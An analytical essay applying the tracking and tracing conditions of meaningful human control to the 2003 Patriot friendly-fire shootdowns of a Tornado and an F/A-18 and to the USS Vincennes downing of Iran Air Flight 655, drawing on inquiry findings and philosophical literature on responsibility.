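# The 2003 Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns and the USS Vincennes, analysed by the tracking and tracing conditions

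## How an air-defence crew decides to fire

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews twice shot down friendly aircraft with Patriot, a ground-based missile system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and ballistic missiles. The first aircraft was a British Tornado bomber and the second was a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, and three airmen died. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner crossing the Persian Gulf to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard.

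In all of these cases, computers did much of the finding and following of targets, while people kept some power to order or stop a shot. Writers on autonomous weapons return to these cases for that reason. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined both Patriot and the Vincennes and concluded that human control had already become effectively meaningless in some targeting decisions. Whether they are right depends on what the crews could do in the minutes they had.

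A fourth incident, in which nobody died, belongs with the three shootdowns. Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto it. The pilot used an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had mistaken the Tornado for this kind of missile.

| Date | Weapon | What it hit | What the crew took it for | Deaths |
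|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 1988 | Standard missiles from the cruiser USS Vincennes | Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus airliner | An Iranian F-14 fighter | 290 |
| 22 March 2003 | Patriot | Royal Air Force Tornado | An Iraqi anti-radiation missile | 2 |
| 24 March 2003 | Anti-radiation missile from a US Air Force F-16 | The radar of a US Patriot battery | An enemy anti-aircraft missile site | 0 |
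| 2 April 2003 | Patriot | US Navy F/A-18 | An Iraqi ballistic missile | 1 |

The missile struck the Tornado at 23:48 universal time on 22 March, which was 02:48 on the 23rd in Kuwait, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the published summary of the RAF inquiry. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official finding on the F/A-18, that operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake. The death toll for Flight 655 comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted the F-16's attack as Patriot's third friendly-fire incident of the war.

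### From detection to launch

The Tornado engagement is easy to follow step by step because so few people took part in it. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, set out the actions of the aircraft and the battery side by side. The bomber was returning from a mission over Iraq. The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, and its radar picked up the Tornado once it was back in Kuwaiti airspace.

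At that point the computer opens a radar track, a regularly updated record of one detected object's position, height, speed and direction. Patriot's operators sit in a closed cabin, the engagement control station, and never see the aircraft. They work from the radar track, the symbol the computer has attached to it, and whatever they hear from other units.

The symbol comes from classification, in which software assigns the object a type. Patriot recognises hostile missiles chiefly by comparing their flight profile with stored criteria. When the Tornado began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base, its profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The software can reclassify an object if its flight path changes. Location can count as well. Bode and Watts describe how air-defence systems check an object's path against zones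 based on the known routes of civil and friendly aircraft. If several objects look hostile at once, the computer ranks them.

In 1988 a person on the Vincennes misidentified the aircraft, rather than a computer as in the 2003 shootdowns. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that the ship's combat system, Aegis, did not identify types of aircraft, and that a member of the watch misread a transponder signal and announced the airliner as an F-14.

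A crew can check a label with identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. IFF has five modes, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. Civil air traffic control uses the same technique to follow airliners. The Patriot crew queried the Tornado and got no reply.

A correct encrypted reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is poor evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder doesn't reply either. In *FM 44-46*, a US Army manual for a smaller air-defence missile, no reply or a wrong reply means only that the target's identity is unknown. Patriot's criteria gave silence more weight, because the software used the lack of an IFF response as one of the characteristics for recognising a hostile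 missile. The IFF query was therefore not a fully independent check on the software's classification.

How strongly a missing transponder reply suggests an enemy depends on the mix of friendly and enemy objects in the sky. The Defense Science Board reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war and that Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, which it put at roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy one. If, for illustration, the transponder failed to answer on one sortie in a thousand, there would be 41 silent friendly aircraft and nine missiles. An object the crew knew only to be silent would then be friendly about four times in five. The assumed failure rate may be too low, since the board also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war. The flight profile is meant to shift those odds, but it can do so only if the criteria separate missiles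 from aircraft well.

The crew must also follow the rules of engagement, the orders stating when a unit may fire. In 2003 Patriot's task was defence against ballistic missiles, plus self-defence against anti-radiation missiles, and it was not assigned to shoot at aircraft. A crew that saw an unknown aircraft on the screen was not supposed to fire at it. If the same object appeared under the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, the crew could fire at once in self-defence. The RAF inquiry found that this crew had complied with its rules, which relied on the label and required no further check of what the object was.

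The Vincennes sailed under broader orders, which left far more to judgement. After Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they could act on signs of hostile intent and need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. The rules also put the burden of proof on the approaching aircraft. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewing the investigation, held that the captain had to treat the contact as he would an F-14 as long as it remained possibly hostile.

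The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and the captain of the Vincennes had less than five. Patriot's operators can also abort a missile in flight, but they have little chance to do so because the interceptor travels at several times the speed of sound and they would need a reason to doubt what they had believed a few seconds earlier. Still, the Army took this chance seriously enough that a board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for an officer who had not stopped the shot at the F/A-18.

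### Who may give the order

A Patriot battery consists of one radar, a control station and a set of launchers. According to the U.S. Army's 1997 field manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the battery is the lowest level at which the system fights, but units normally fight as a battalion. The battalion directs several batteries from its own command post, the Information and Coordination Central. Above the battalion, the Air Force has operational control of Patriot units, and its controlling authority grants permission to engage (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the Army's study of the 2003 shootdowns.

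The arrangement makes sense because each higher level sees more of the sky. A battery knows what its own radar shows, the battalion can compare information from several batteries, and the Air Force knows which of its aircraft are coming home and by what route. At least in principle, an order that comes down this chain has gone through someone who could have recognised the target.

A battery that believed an anti-radiation missile was approaching could fire in self-defence without asking permission, because the missile would be aimed at the crew's own radar. This gave full authority to the people with the narrowest view of the situation when they had most reason to be frightened. Communications were also weak. The Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, with its battalion headquarters as its closest connection and sometimes a poor one. The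 RAF inquiry said the battery that shot down the Tornado was operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew lacked a direct link to their battalion, not that the weapon fired by itself.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically authorised the shot. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. He also warned that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

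### Automatic and semi-automatic mode

That shortage of time is also why Patriot has two ways of firing. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a human authorises the engagement, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". In automatic mode it fires unless the operator supervising it sees something wrong and stops it, which they call having a human "on the loop".

According to Hawley, one of the contractor's engineers told him that the automatic mode's control logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once it was authorised, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle itself. That design was reasonable for Safeguard because a mass attack could overwhelm human operators, and little else at that altitude was likely to be mistaken for a warhead.

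Shorter-range ballistic missiles also leave defenders little time. Ignoring air resistance, a missile with a range of 150 kilometres spends about three minutes in the air on its most efficient arc. The defenders' radar sees only part of the flight, and the computer must work out where the missile will come down and launch early enough to meet it. Hawley judges this process too complex and too short for people to take a direct part in each step. The computer's task is easier in one respect, because once the missile's engine stops, it follows a predictable curve that no friendly pilot flies on the way home. If the object really is a ballistic missile, waiting for people to deliberate uses up much of the time needed to intercept it and gains very little.

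Patriot works at lower altitudes than Safeguard did, in airspace crowded with aircraft, where radar tracks are much easier to misread. Hawley calls its engagement software "brittle", meaning that it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. He also complains that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement once it is under way. The Defense Science Board made a related criticism of how the Army ran the system in 2003. Crews followed a largely automatic procedure and had learned in training to trust the software. The board thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties.

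Human control is a matter of degree in both semi-automatic and automatic mode. Bode and Watts argue that when a system works at machine speed, the requirement for human approval can in practice become a time-limited veto. An operator who has a minute to decide and no information beyond a symbol marking the track as a missile will probably approve what the computer proposes. Their argument is sound, but it leaves out what happens when the crew does nothing. If the crew hesitates, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode. For a friendly aircraft whose radar track has been misread, that difference may be the only protection left.

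An engagement can therefore go wrong without anyone breaking a rule, which makes it hard to say what failed. One possibility is that the whole system, meaning the weapon together with its operators, displays, procedures and rules, did not respond to the reasons for holding fire. The Tornado was a bomber on its way home, which is a very strong reason not to shoot, but that fact may have had no effect on whether the missile was launched. The other possibility is that nobody, from the control station up to the designers and commanders, both understood what the system could do and could rightly be held to account for it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned these two concerns into conditions for meaningful human control, the kind of control that lets humans be fairly held responsible for what a system does. For the Tornado, the F/A-18 and Flight 655,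 the question is whether the system failed to respond to the right reasons, whether nobody both understood it and could answer for it, or both.

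## The tracking and tracing conditions

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a demand in the campaign over autonomous weapons. Article 36, a UK-based group that works on weapons and international law, held that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so stay morally responsible for them. Diplomats and scholars quickly took up the phrase, but few could say what it required of a weapon's designers or crew. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They do not discuss Patriot or the Vincennes, so any verdict on either case that uses their conditions is an application of their theory, not one of their findings.

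Like Bode and Watts, they think having a person present to approve the shot is not enough. They looked for a better account of control in the philosophy of free will, where people have long argued about which acts a person controls well enough to deserve praise or blame.

### Guidance control

The tracking and tracing conditions draw on the account of guidance control in a 1998 book by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A person has guidance control over an act when the process that produced the act responds to reasons and is the person's own.

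In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) explains that a process responds to reasons if it leads the person to recognise strong reasons to act or refrain in many circumstances, and to follow them in at least some. The standard is deliberately moderate because people who sometimes ignore good reasons are still responsible for what they do. It excludes cases such as an agoraphobic who sees someone in the street needing rescue and recognises that he ought to help, but cannot make himself go outside.

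Ownership deals with a different kind of excuse, such as brainwashing, where a person may reason well but from motives that somebody else has planted. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make a process their own by taking responsibility for it. This requires them to see that their choices have effects and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects, and to hold both views on the basis of appropriate evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random and has to accept the blame for the result.

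Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning that they think people can be responsible for acts that have ordinary physical causes. Their theory is useful for weapons because guidance control depends only on what a process responds to and whose process it is. If responsibility depended on a special power of choice that only humans have, every step handed to a computer might take some of it away. Under guidance control, a process that runs partly through a radar and a computer can still qualify. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore applied the theory to the whole combination of weapon, people and rules, which they call a socio-technical system, instead of the process inside one person's head. Responsiveness to reasons became their tracking condition, and ownership became their tracing condition.

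### Following the facts

The 2018 paper uses Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge to define responsiveness precisely. Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but counterexamples had shown that this definition counts some lucky guesses as knowledge. In the paper's example, a viewer watches Federer serve for the match against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, turns off the television and concludes that Federer has won. In fact, rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer had won. When play resumes, Federer wins this year's final too. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

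Nozick's solution is to require more than a true belief. For a person S and a statement P, these two conditionals must also hold:

1. If it were not the case that P, S would not believe that P.
2. If it were the case that P, S would believe that P.

The Wimbledon viewer fails the first of these. The wording "if it were" matters because, in elementary logic, "if P is false, S does not believe P" is true whenever P is true, so it could never rule out a lucky guess. Nozick's conditionals concern what would happen in situations that resemble the real one. The second conditional therefore adds a requirement even when P is true, namely that S would still believe P if the details were slightly different but P were still true.

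Nozick ties belief to the method a person uses, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon's sensors and software as that method. If a soldier uses the system to find out whether children are at a target, it should report them when they are there and report none when they are not.

They illustrate failure with a program that learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classifies new pictures very well, but it has only learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs it was trained on and not in the husky photographs.

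| Photograph | Program's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Yes |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Yes |
| Husky in snow | Wolf | No |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | No |

The husky in snow violates Nozick's first conditional, because the animal is not a wolf and the program still answers "wolf". The wolf on grass violates the second, because the animal is a wolf and the program does not answer "wolf". A good test score can hide both errors. Suppose 95% of the wolf photographs show snow and 95% of the husky photographs do not. The program would then get 95% of such pictures right, but it would label every dog at a winter sled race a wolf. Air-defence software can have the same fault. If every object on a missile-like path in a trial is a missile, the trial cannot show what the software does with a bomber on that path.

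Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that work with probabilities, provided that they are reliable enough for their purpose, but they do not say how reliable that is. They also point out that whether an instrument is reliable enough can depend on who is using it. If a fuel gauge always reads 10% too high, a crew that knows about the fault can still work out how much fuel is left, while a crew that doesn't know will be misled. So even if two Patriot batteries have identical software, one may follow the facts and the other may not, because only one crew knows which labels to distrust.

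A single shootdown therefore does not settle whether a system follows the facts, because Nozick's conditionals describe how the system would behave across a range of cases. An accident is evidence that the system fails to follow them, and strong evidence if the same thing would have happened to the next aircraft on a similar path.

### Following human reasons

The tracking condition requires a system to keep its users' beliefs in line with the facts and to respond to and act on their moral reasons. Accurate detection is not enough, because a weapon could detect children beside a target without error and fire anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that the system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effect. They use "tracking" in Nozick's sense,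 which is unrelated to radar tracking.

Suppose a commander holds back an attack because she believes there are children at the target. If they turn out to be young men carrying explosives, her reasons may change, and the system should be able to change its behaviour accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare the actions of a system that cannot do this to those of a person in the grip of a phobia or a powerful drug. A human mind still causes the actions, but reasons no longer guide them.

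When a system fails to follow the facts, it often fails to follow reasons as a result. The 2018 paper's military example is Goalkeeper, an automatic gun that protects ships from missiles. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, it classified an Exocet fired by Argentina during the Falklands War as friendly because the missile was French. The history is doubtful, since the Royal Navy fitted Goalkeeper to its ships only after that war, but the example still illustrates the point. The system classified the missile by its maker when the commanders cared about who had fired it, so it could not act on their reason for having the gun, which was to shoot down enemy missiles.

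*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of technologies for managing crises, divides the tracking condition into two design tasks, which are deciding which moral reasons are relevant and including sensors that can detect the facts bearing on them. In air defence, the IFF query is a sensor of this kind. Crews have a moral reason not to shoot at their own side, and the transponder's reply is one of the few ways the weapon system can detect that an aircraft is friendly.

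The condition applies to the whole socio-technical system, so a system with bad software can still meet it if some procedure catches the software's errors in time. Designers can also change the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists might still meet the condition on roads that keep cyclists out of its way. The equivalent for Patriot would be to route friendly aircraft away from places and flight paths where the software tends to confuse them with missiles.

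### Whose reasons count

On the 2018 account, a system that ignores its operator can still be under human control. It can meet the tracking condition by responding well enough to the relevant reasons of designers, programmers, lawmakers or policymakers. A self-driving car that refuses to break the speed limit, for example, follows the lawmakers' reasons rather than the driver's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that nobody can say in advance whose reasons are relevant, because that depends on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances.

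The reasons a system tracks need not be good ones either. In one example, a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because of the advantage it gives her. The weapon does what she wants, and she understands it and is plainly to blame, so both conditions hold. Meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable.

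Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later proposed ordering the competing reasons by how close they are to the act. Proximal reasons are simple and immediate, while distal ones are broader and usually further away in time. Veluwenkamp quotes their example of a car that steers right. The driver's intention to leave the motorway is a proximal reason. Her plan to get home and her wish to be rested for work tomorrow are more distal, and social norms and laws are more distal still.

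Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, sets out a suggested rule for self-driving cars, under which the car should act on the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. When a driver called Lucy wants to steer for herself, the car lets her, but it takes over when she fails to slow down for an obstruction, because she also wants to arrive safely. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, conclude more generally that a system can respond perfectly to proximal reasons and still fail to respond to distal ones.

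The same lesson applies to air defence. A Patriot crew's proximal reason for firing is to destroy an incoming object, and the distal reason is to protect coalition forces, including their pilots. A launcher that fires promptly on the crew's order serves the proximal reason even when the object is a coalition aircraft. The proposed rule would put the distal reason first, but it can help only if something in the system reveals the conflict, so it would not protect a pilot whose aircraft everyone in the chain believes to be a missile.

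Veluwenkamp argues that this discussion overlooks an ambiguity about what kind of reason the system should follow. A motivating reason is the consideration somebody acts on, and it depends on what they believe. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly thinks it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. According to Veluwenkamp, writers on meaningful human control had mostly described motivating reasons, such as intentions and plans, when the theory needs normative ones. His argument is that theories like Fischer and Ravizza's excuse addicts because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping, even though they respond readily to the desires that motivate them.

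Veluwenkamp does not discuss the shootdowns, but the distinction between motivating and normative reasons matters a great deal in judging them. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a motivating reason to fire, their belief that it was a missile, and a strong normative reason to hold fire, the fact that the aircraft was friendly. The weapon followed the first reason exactly but not the second, so whether it tracked the crew's reasons depends on which kind the tracking condition is about. The demand to follow the facts would expose the crew's false belief on either reading, which makes the choice less important. Veluwenkamp's normative reading is still better for judging accidents, because on the other reading a weapon could get credit for carrying out its crew's mistakes.

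Veluwenkamp's reading creates a problem. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, treat normative reasons as agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. If so, the fact that an airliner is full of passengers is a reason for the operator, the captain and the software designer alike, and we cannot identify which of them is responsible by showing that a system follows or fails to follow this reason. Veluwenkamp considers three solutions: deny that reasons are agent-neutral, go back to motivating reasons, or let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible. He prefers the last.

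Baum and colleagues argue instead that people hold reasons by virtue of their roles. A supervisor, for example, has a duty to particular students, even if everybody shares the value behind that duty. A system that follows role-based reasons therefore follows a particular person's reasons. They accept that this limits the theory to cases in which such a person exists. The limit may matter little here, because military organisations are full of defined roles. Even so, Veluwenkamp's account is more convenient for examining an accident, because it separates the question of what the weapon responded to from the question of who must answer for it.

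The dispute over whose reasons count matters more for the Vincennes than for the Patriot shootdowns. Nobody in the American chain of command wanted to shoot down a Tornado or an F/A-18, so the choice between the operator's reasons and the commander's makes little difference in those cases. On the Vincennes, the captain's duty to protect his ship, the commanders' rules putting the burden of proof on an approaching aircraft, and the legal protection of civilians could all conflict.

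Kozlovski adds that reasons may not single out one best act even when everyone agrees on what they are. In his example, an officer deciding how to deal with mutinous soldiers must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A computer could assign a number to each consideration and add them up, but Kozlovski thinks the result would be absurd because the considerations have no common unit. He makes the same objection to scoring reasons by their closeness to the act. The problem may arise when a captain has to weigh the lives of his own crew against those of possible passengers on an unidentified aircraft, but not when the crew knows the aircraft is an airliner, since the reasons against firing are then overwhelming.

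### One person who understands and answers

The tracing condition concerns people. Somebody involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects, given their role.

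A single person has to meet both requirements at once, so it is not enough for an engineer to know the machine and an officer to accept the blame.

Philosophers already used "tracing" in a narrower sense, to connect a person's act to that same person's earlier choice. Their standard example is a drunk driver who causes a crash. The driver may be too impaired at that moment to count as responsible, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink, which the driver made while sober and knowing the danger. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, there would be no such decision to trace back to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had to extend this idea to many people connected partly through a machine.

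One example is an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, which pilots should normally obey in an emergency but can override. Pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the equipment will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this duty and is then trapped by the system may be responsible because of the earlier omission. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of those people failed in their duty, responsibility may trace back to them and leave the pilot blameless. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unreasonably hard.

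The tracing condition therefore requires more than good records. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a human to answer for the consequences. An investigator with a complete recording of an engagement might still find nobody who meets both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also intend the condition to help prevent accidents, because someone who knows a system's limits and expects to answer for it is able and motivated to prevent them.

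### How a responsibility gap opens

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how the tracing condition can fail without anyone intending harm. The programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limitations well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training or experience, overestimate what the weapon can do. When it kills the wrong people, no individual had both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one meets the conditions for being held responsible.

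The scenario is believable because programmers don't choose targets and commanders can't inspect code, so each group's assumption about the other is understandable. Making commanders formally responsible does not solve the problem, because it does not give them the knowledge they need. The former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon has listed what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon, including whether it can obey the law in that area, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, and how secure its software is. Relying on computers may also make people feel less responsible for the outcome.

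The scenario exposes a weakness in the wording of the tracing condition, which accepts a person who is merely "in the position to understand" that others may hold them to account. The programmers in the example don't feel responsible, but they could probably have worked out that people would blame them for hiding or neglecting a dangerous fault. On a lenient reading, they satisfy both requirements, so there is no gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven evidently mean something stricter, since they also say that control may be missing when commanders do not perceive the weapon's actions as their own. For a past accident, it makes sense to ask both what people understood and what they had a fair chance to understand, because a manager who ignored a test report on his desk is in a different position from one who never received it.

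It is also unclear how much a person must know to understand a system's capabilities. Kozlovski asks whether knowing how the system usually behaves is enough, or whether one needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and notes that the framework leaves this open so that it can suit different settings. For an air-defence weapon, a sensible middle course would be to require knowledge of the errors that could kill someone. An operator can learn that the system sometimes labels a descending aircraft as a missile without reading the classification code.

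Other writers would fill the gap differently. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) proposes that a group can be jointly responsible. This might be a fair way to assign responsibility after a death, but it gives up the protection of having one person who knew enough to intervene. Gong (2025) would hold people responsible if they had earlier given up control voluntarily and expected to benefit personally from doing so, which is close to the case of the drunk driver. But the requirement of personal benefit fits badly with military staff who choose an automatic mode because they think it will save lives.

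The one informed and accountable person required need not be the person who fires the weapon. Nathan Wood argues that limits and targeting parameters set before deployment can keep responsibility clear even for weapons that select and attack targets without a human in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can operate at a distance, but doubt that existing military procedures are enough to ensure it. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, criticises an earlier framework for autonomous weapons for including only the operator, although many other people influence what the weapon does. Calvert also describes a method, developed for self-driving cars, that scores how far each person involved can exercise meaningful control. An inquiry that looks only at the operator risks creating what Madeleine Elish calls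 a moral crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

### Four questions for a past shootdown

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present both conditions as necessary. A weapon that fails either one is outside meaningful human control, whereas passing both does not strictly prove that it is inside. The test is therefore better at detecting a lack of control than at certifying its presence. Applied to a shootdown that has already happened, it comes down to four questions:

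1. **Did the system follow the facts?** The weapon and its crew shot at the wrong thing, so they failed at least once. The evidence needed is whether they would also have fired on other harmless aircraft in similar circumstances, and whether they could have recognised a real attacker.
2. **Did it follow the relevant human reasons, and whose were they?** The answer should rest on the reasons that really applied, as well as on what the crew believed at the time.
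3. **Who understood the system's limits?** The search should extend beyond the crew to designers, testers, trainers and commanders, and should separate those who knew from those who could have found out.
4. **Did that same person see that they would have to answer for what the system did?** If the people who knew the limits thought that the responsibility lay elsewhere, and the people who accepted it did not know the limits, the tracing condition fails.

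## The Tornado shot down on 22 March 2003

### The flight home

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair of RAF bombers returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main was the pilot and Flight Lieutenant David Williams the navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence dates the shootdown to 22 March, using universal time, but many accounts give 23 March because it was already past midnight in Kuwait. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report by Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, gives 24 March, which is wrong in either time zone.

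Before the engines started, ground crew tested the Tornado's IFF transponder and found it working. The mission over Iraq went as planned. Back in Kuwaiti airspace, the two men repeated their checks and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, air traffic control had cleared the Tornado to land. McCarthy describes the approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the airfield and then dives towards the runway. Main started down from 23,000 feet, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). He had reached 17,938 feet when the missile hit.

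When the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot system labelled it an anti-radiation missile. The battery crew received no reply to their IFF query and fired one missile in self-defence. Main and Williams died instantly, before either had begun to eject.

The RAF Board of Inquiry put the time for the decision at one minute, while The Cove gives three minutes, without a source, for the time from classification to destruction. The Tornado had lost about 5,000 feet, which would be an ordinary descent for an airliner over three minutes but a steep dive over one, so the shorter figure fits McCarthy's description better. The Times reported that the aircraft was about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time. But 16 miles in a minute is 960 miles an hour, well above the speed of sound, which fits the missile the crew thought they saw better than a bomber coming in to land. The crew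 had a deadline only if their classification was correct, and because the aircraft was not a missile, nothing would have hit them if they had let the minute run out.

Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person authorised the shot.

### What the Board of Inquiry blamed

The Board worked in parallel with US Army investigators, who shared their information. It had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from both countries. It concluded that eight factors had contributed to the accident, five of them on the Patriot side.

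The programmed criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering the many types available around the world. The Board thought they should have been "much tauter" and fitted to the threat known to exist in Iraq. McCarthy suggests that they were broad because the Army stations Patriot units all over the world. He also found that the crew could have narrowed them by typing new values into the control station's displays. Their battalion headquarters could have passed the values on by radio, but it sent no such instruction.

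**Rules of engagement.** The Board considered that the self-defence rules were not robust enough to prevent a friendly aircraft from being classified as an anti-radiation missile and then attacked. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, repeated the point in a statement to Parliament. This wording combines two separate steps. The software classified the aircraft, and the rules, which required nothing beyond that classification, applied only afterwards. The Cove adds that the battery was under an order called "Weapons Tight", which allows crews to fire only at targets identified as hostile. The order did not protect the Tornado because the software had already identified it as hostile.

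**Firing doctrine and training.** The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, but that training covered generic threats and did not focus on the weapons Iraq was likely to use or on how to recognise a false alarm. The Board concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

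The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery had no data link to show it what other units could see, and it relied on a neighbouring battery to relay its radio messages to battalion headquarters. The Board thought that a wider view would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. The Cove notes that the other Tornado in the pair had a working transponder, so a fuller picture would have shown that the supposed missile was one of two aircraft flying home. McCarthy doubts that the radio relay could have helped in the time available. He says commanders deliberately chose to operate the battery without its communications equipment so that nearby troops would have some protection from missiles until the equipment arrived.

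The battery's equipment for sending encrypted Mode 4 IFF queries worked throughout, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The Board suspected that this was partly due to the battery's poor connection to headquarters. The codes might not have helped, because if a power failure had silenced the Tornado's whole transponder, it would not have answered a Mode 1 query either. The Board said only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

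The Board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the aircrew didn't know. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The Board ruled out external damage and the possibility that Williams had switched the transponder off. The ground test had covered only Mode 4, as the procedures required. An RAF missile unit regularly checked departing aircraft, but it neither reported this one nor logged a fault, and McCarthy reads that as a sign that the check may not have happened. There is no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission, so it may have been silent since take-off without anyone noticing.

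ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. The Board thought it might have taken a different route if those procedures had allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries and the areas they could fire into. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace, while a land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's Patriot units. Each headquarters had liaison staff, but McCarthy thinks they were ineffective.

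**Instructions to aircrew.** Aircrew had a procedure for flying with a failed transponder, but they could use it only if they knew about the failure. The Board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

### What the software would have called the next aircraft

The Board did not use the tracking condition, so the verdict that follows comes from applying it to the Board's facts.

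The Tornado's classification violated Nozick's first conditional, because the system labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile when it was not one. One error doesn't settle the matter, so the important evidence concerns other aircraft on the same approach. ZG710 was flying the published procedure, so an unusual path doesn't explain the label. The Board also found that a correct Mode 4 reply would have prevented the label. So a friendly aircraft on that approach was safe from the label if its transponder worked, but if the transponder failed, its normal descent could be enough for the system to label it a missile. The system relied on the missing reply much as the image classifier relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies.

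Scharre thought that Patriot could well have misidentified another aircraft as it did the Tornado, given enough encounters, but that the circumstances of the F/A-18 shootdown were probably too rare to repeat. The Army had already seen Patriot mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles in operational tests, as Ding (2024) notes in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software development contributes to military accidents.

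The second conditional is that the system would have recognised a real anti-radiation missile. It probably would have, because its criteria were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world. The war did not test this, because Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces, according to The Times. The anti-radiation missile that hit a Patriot radar came from an American F-16.

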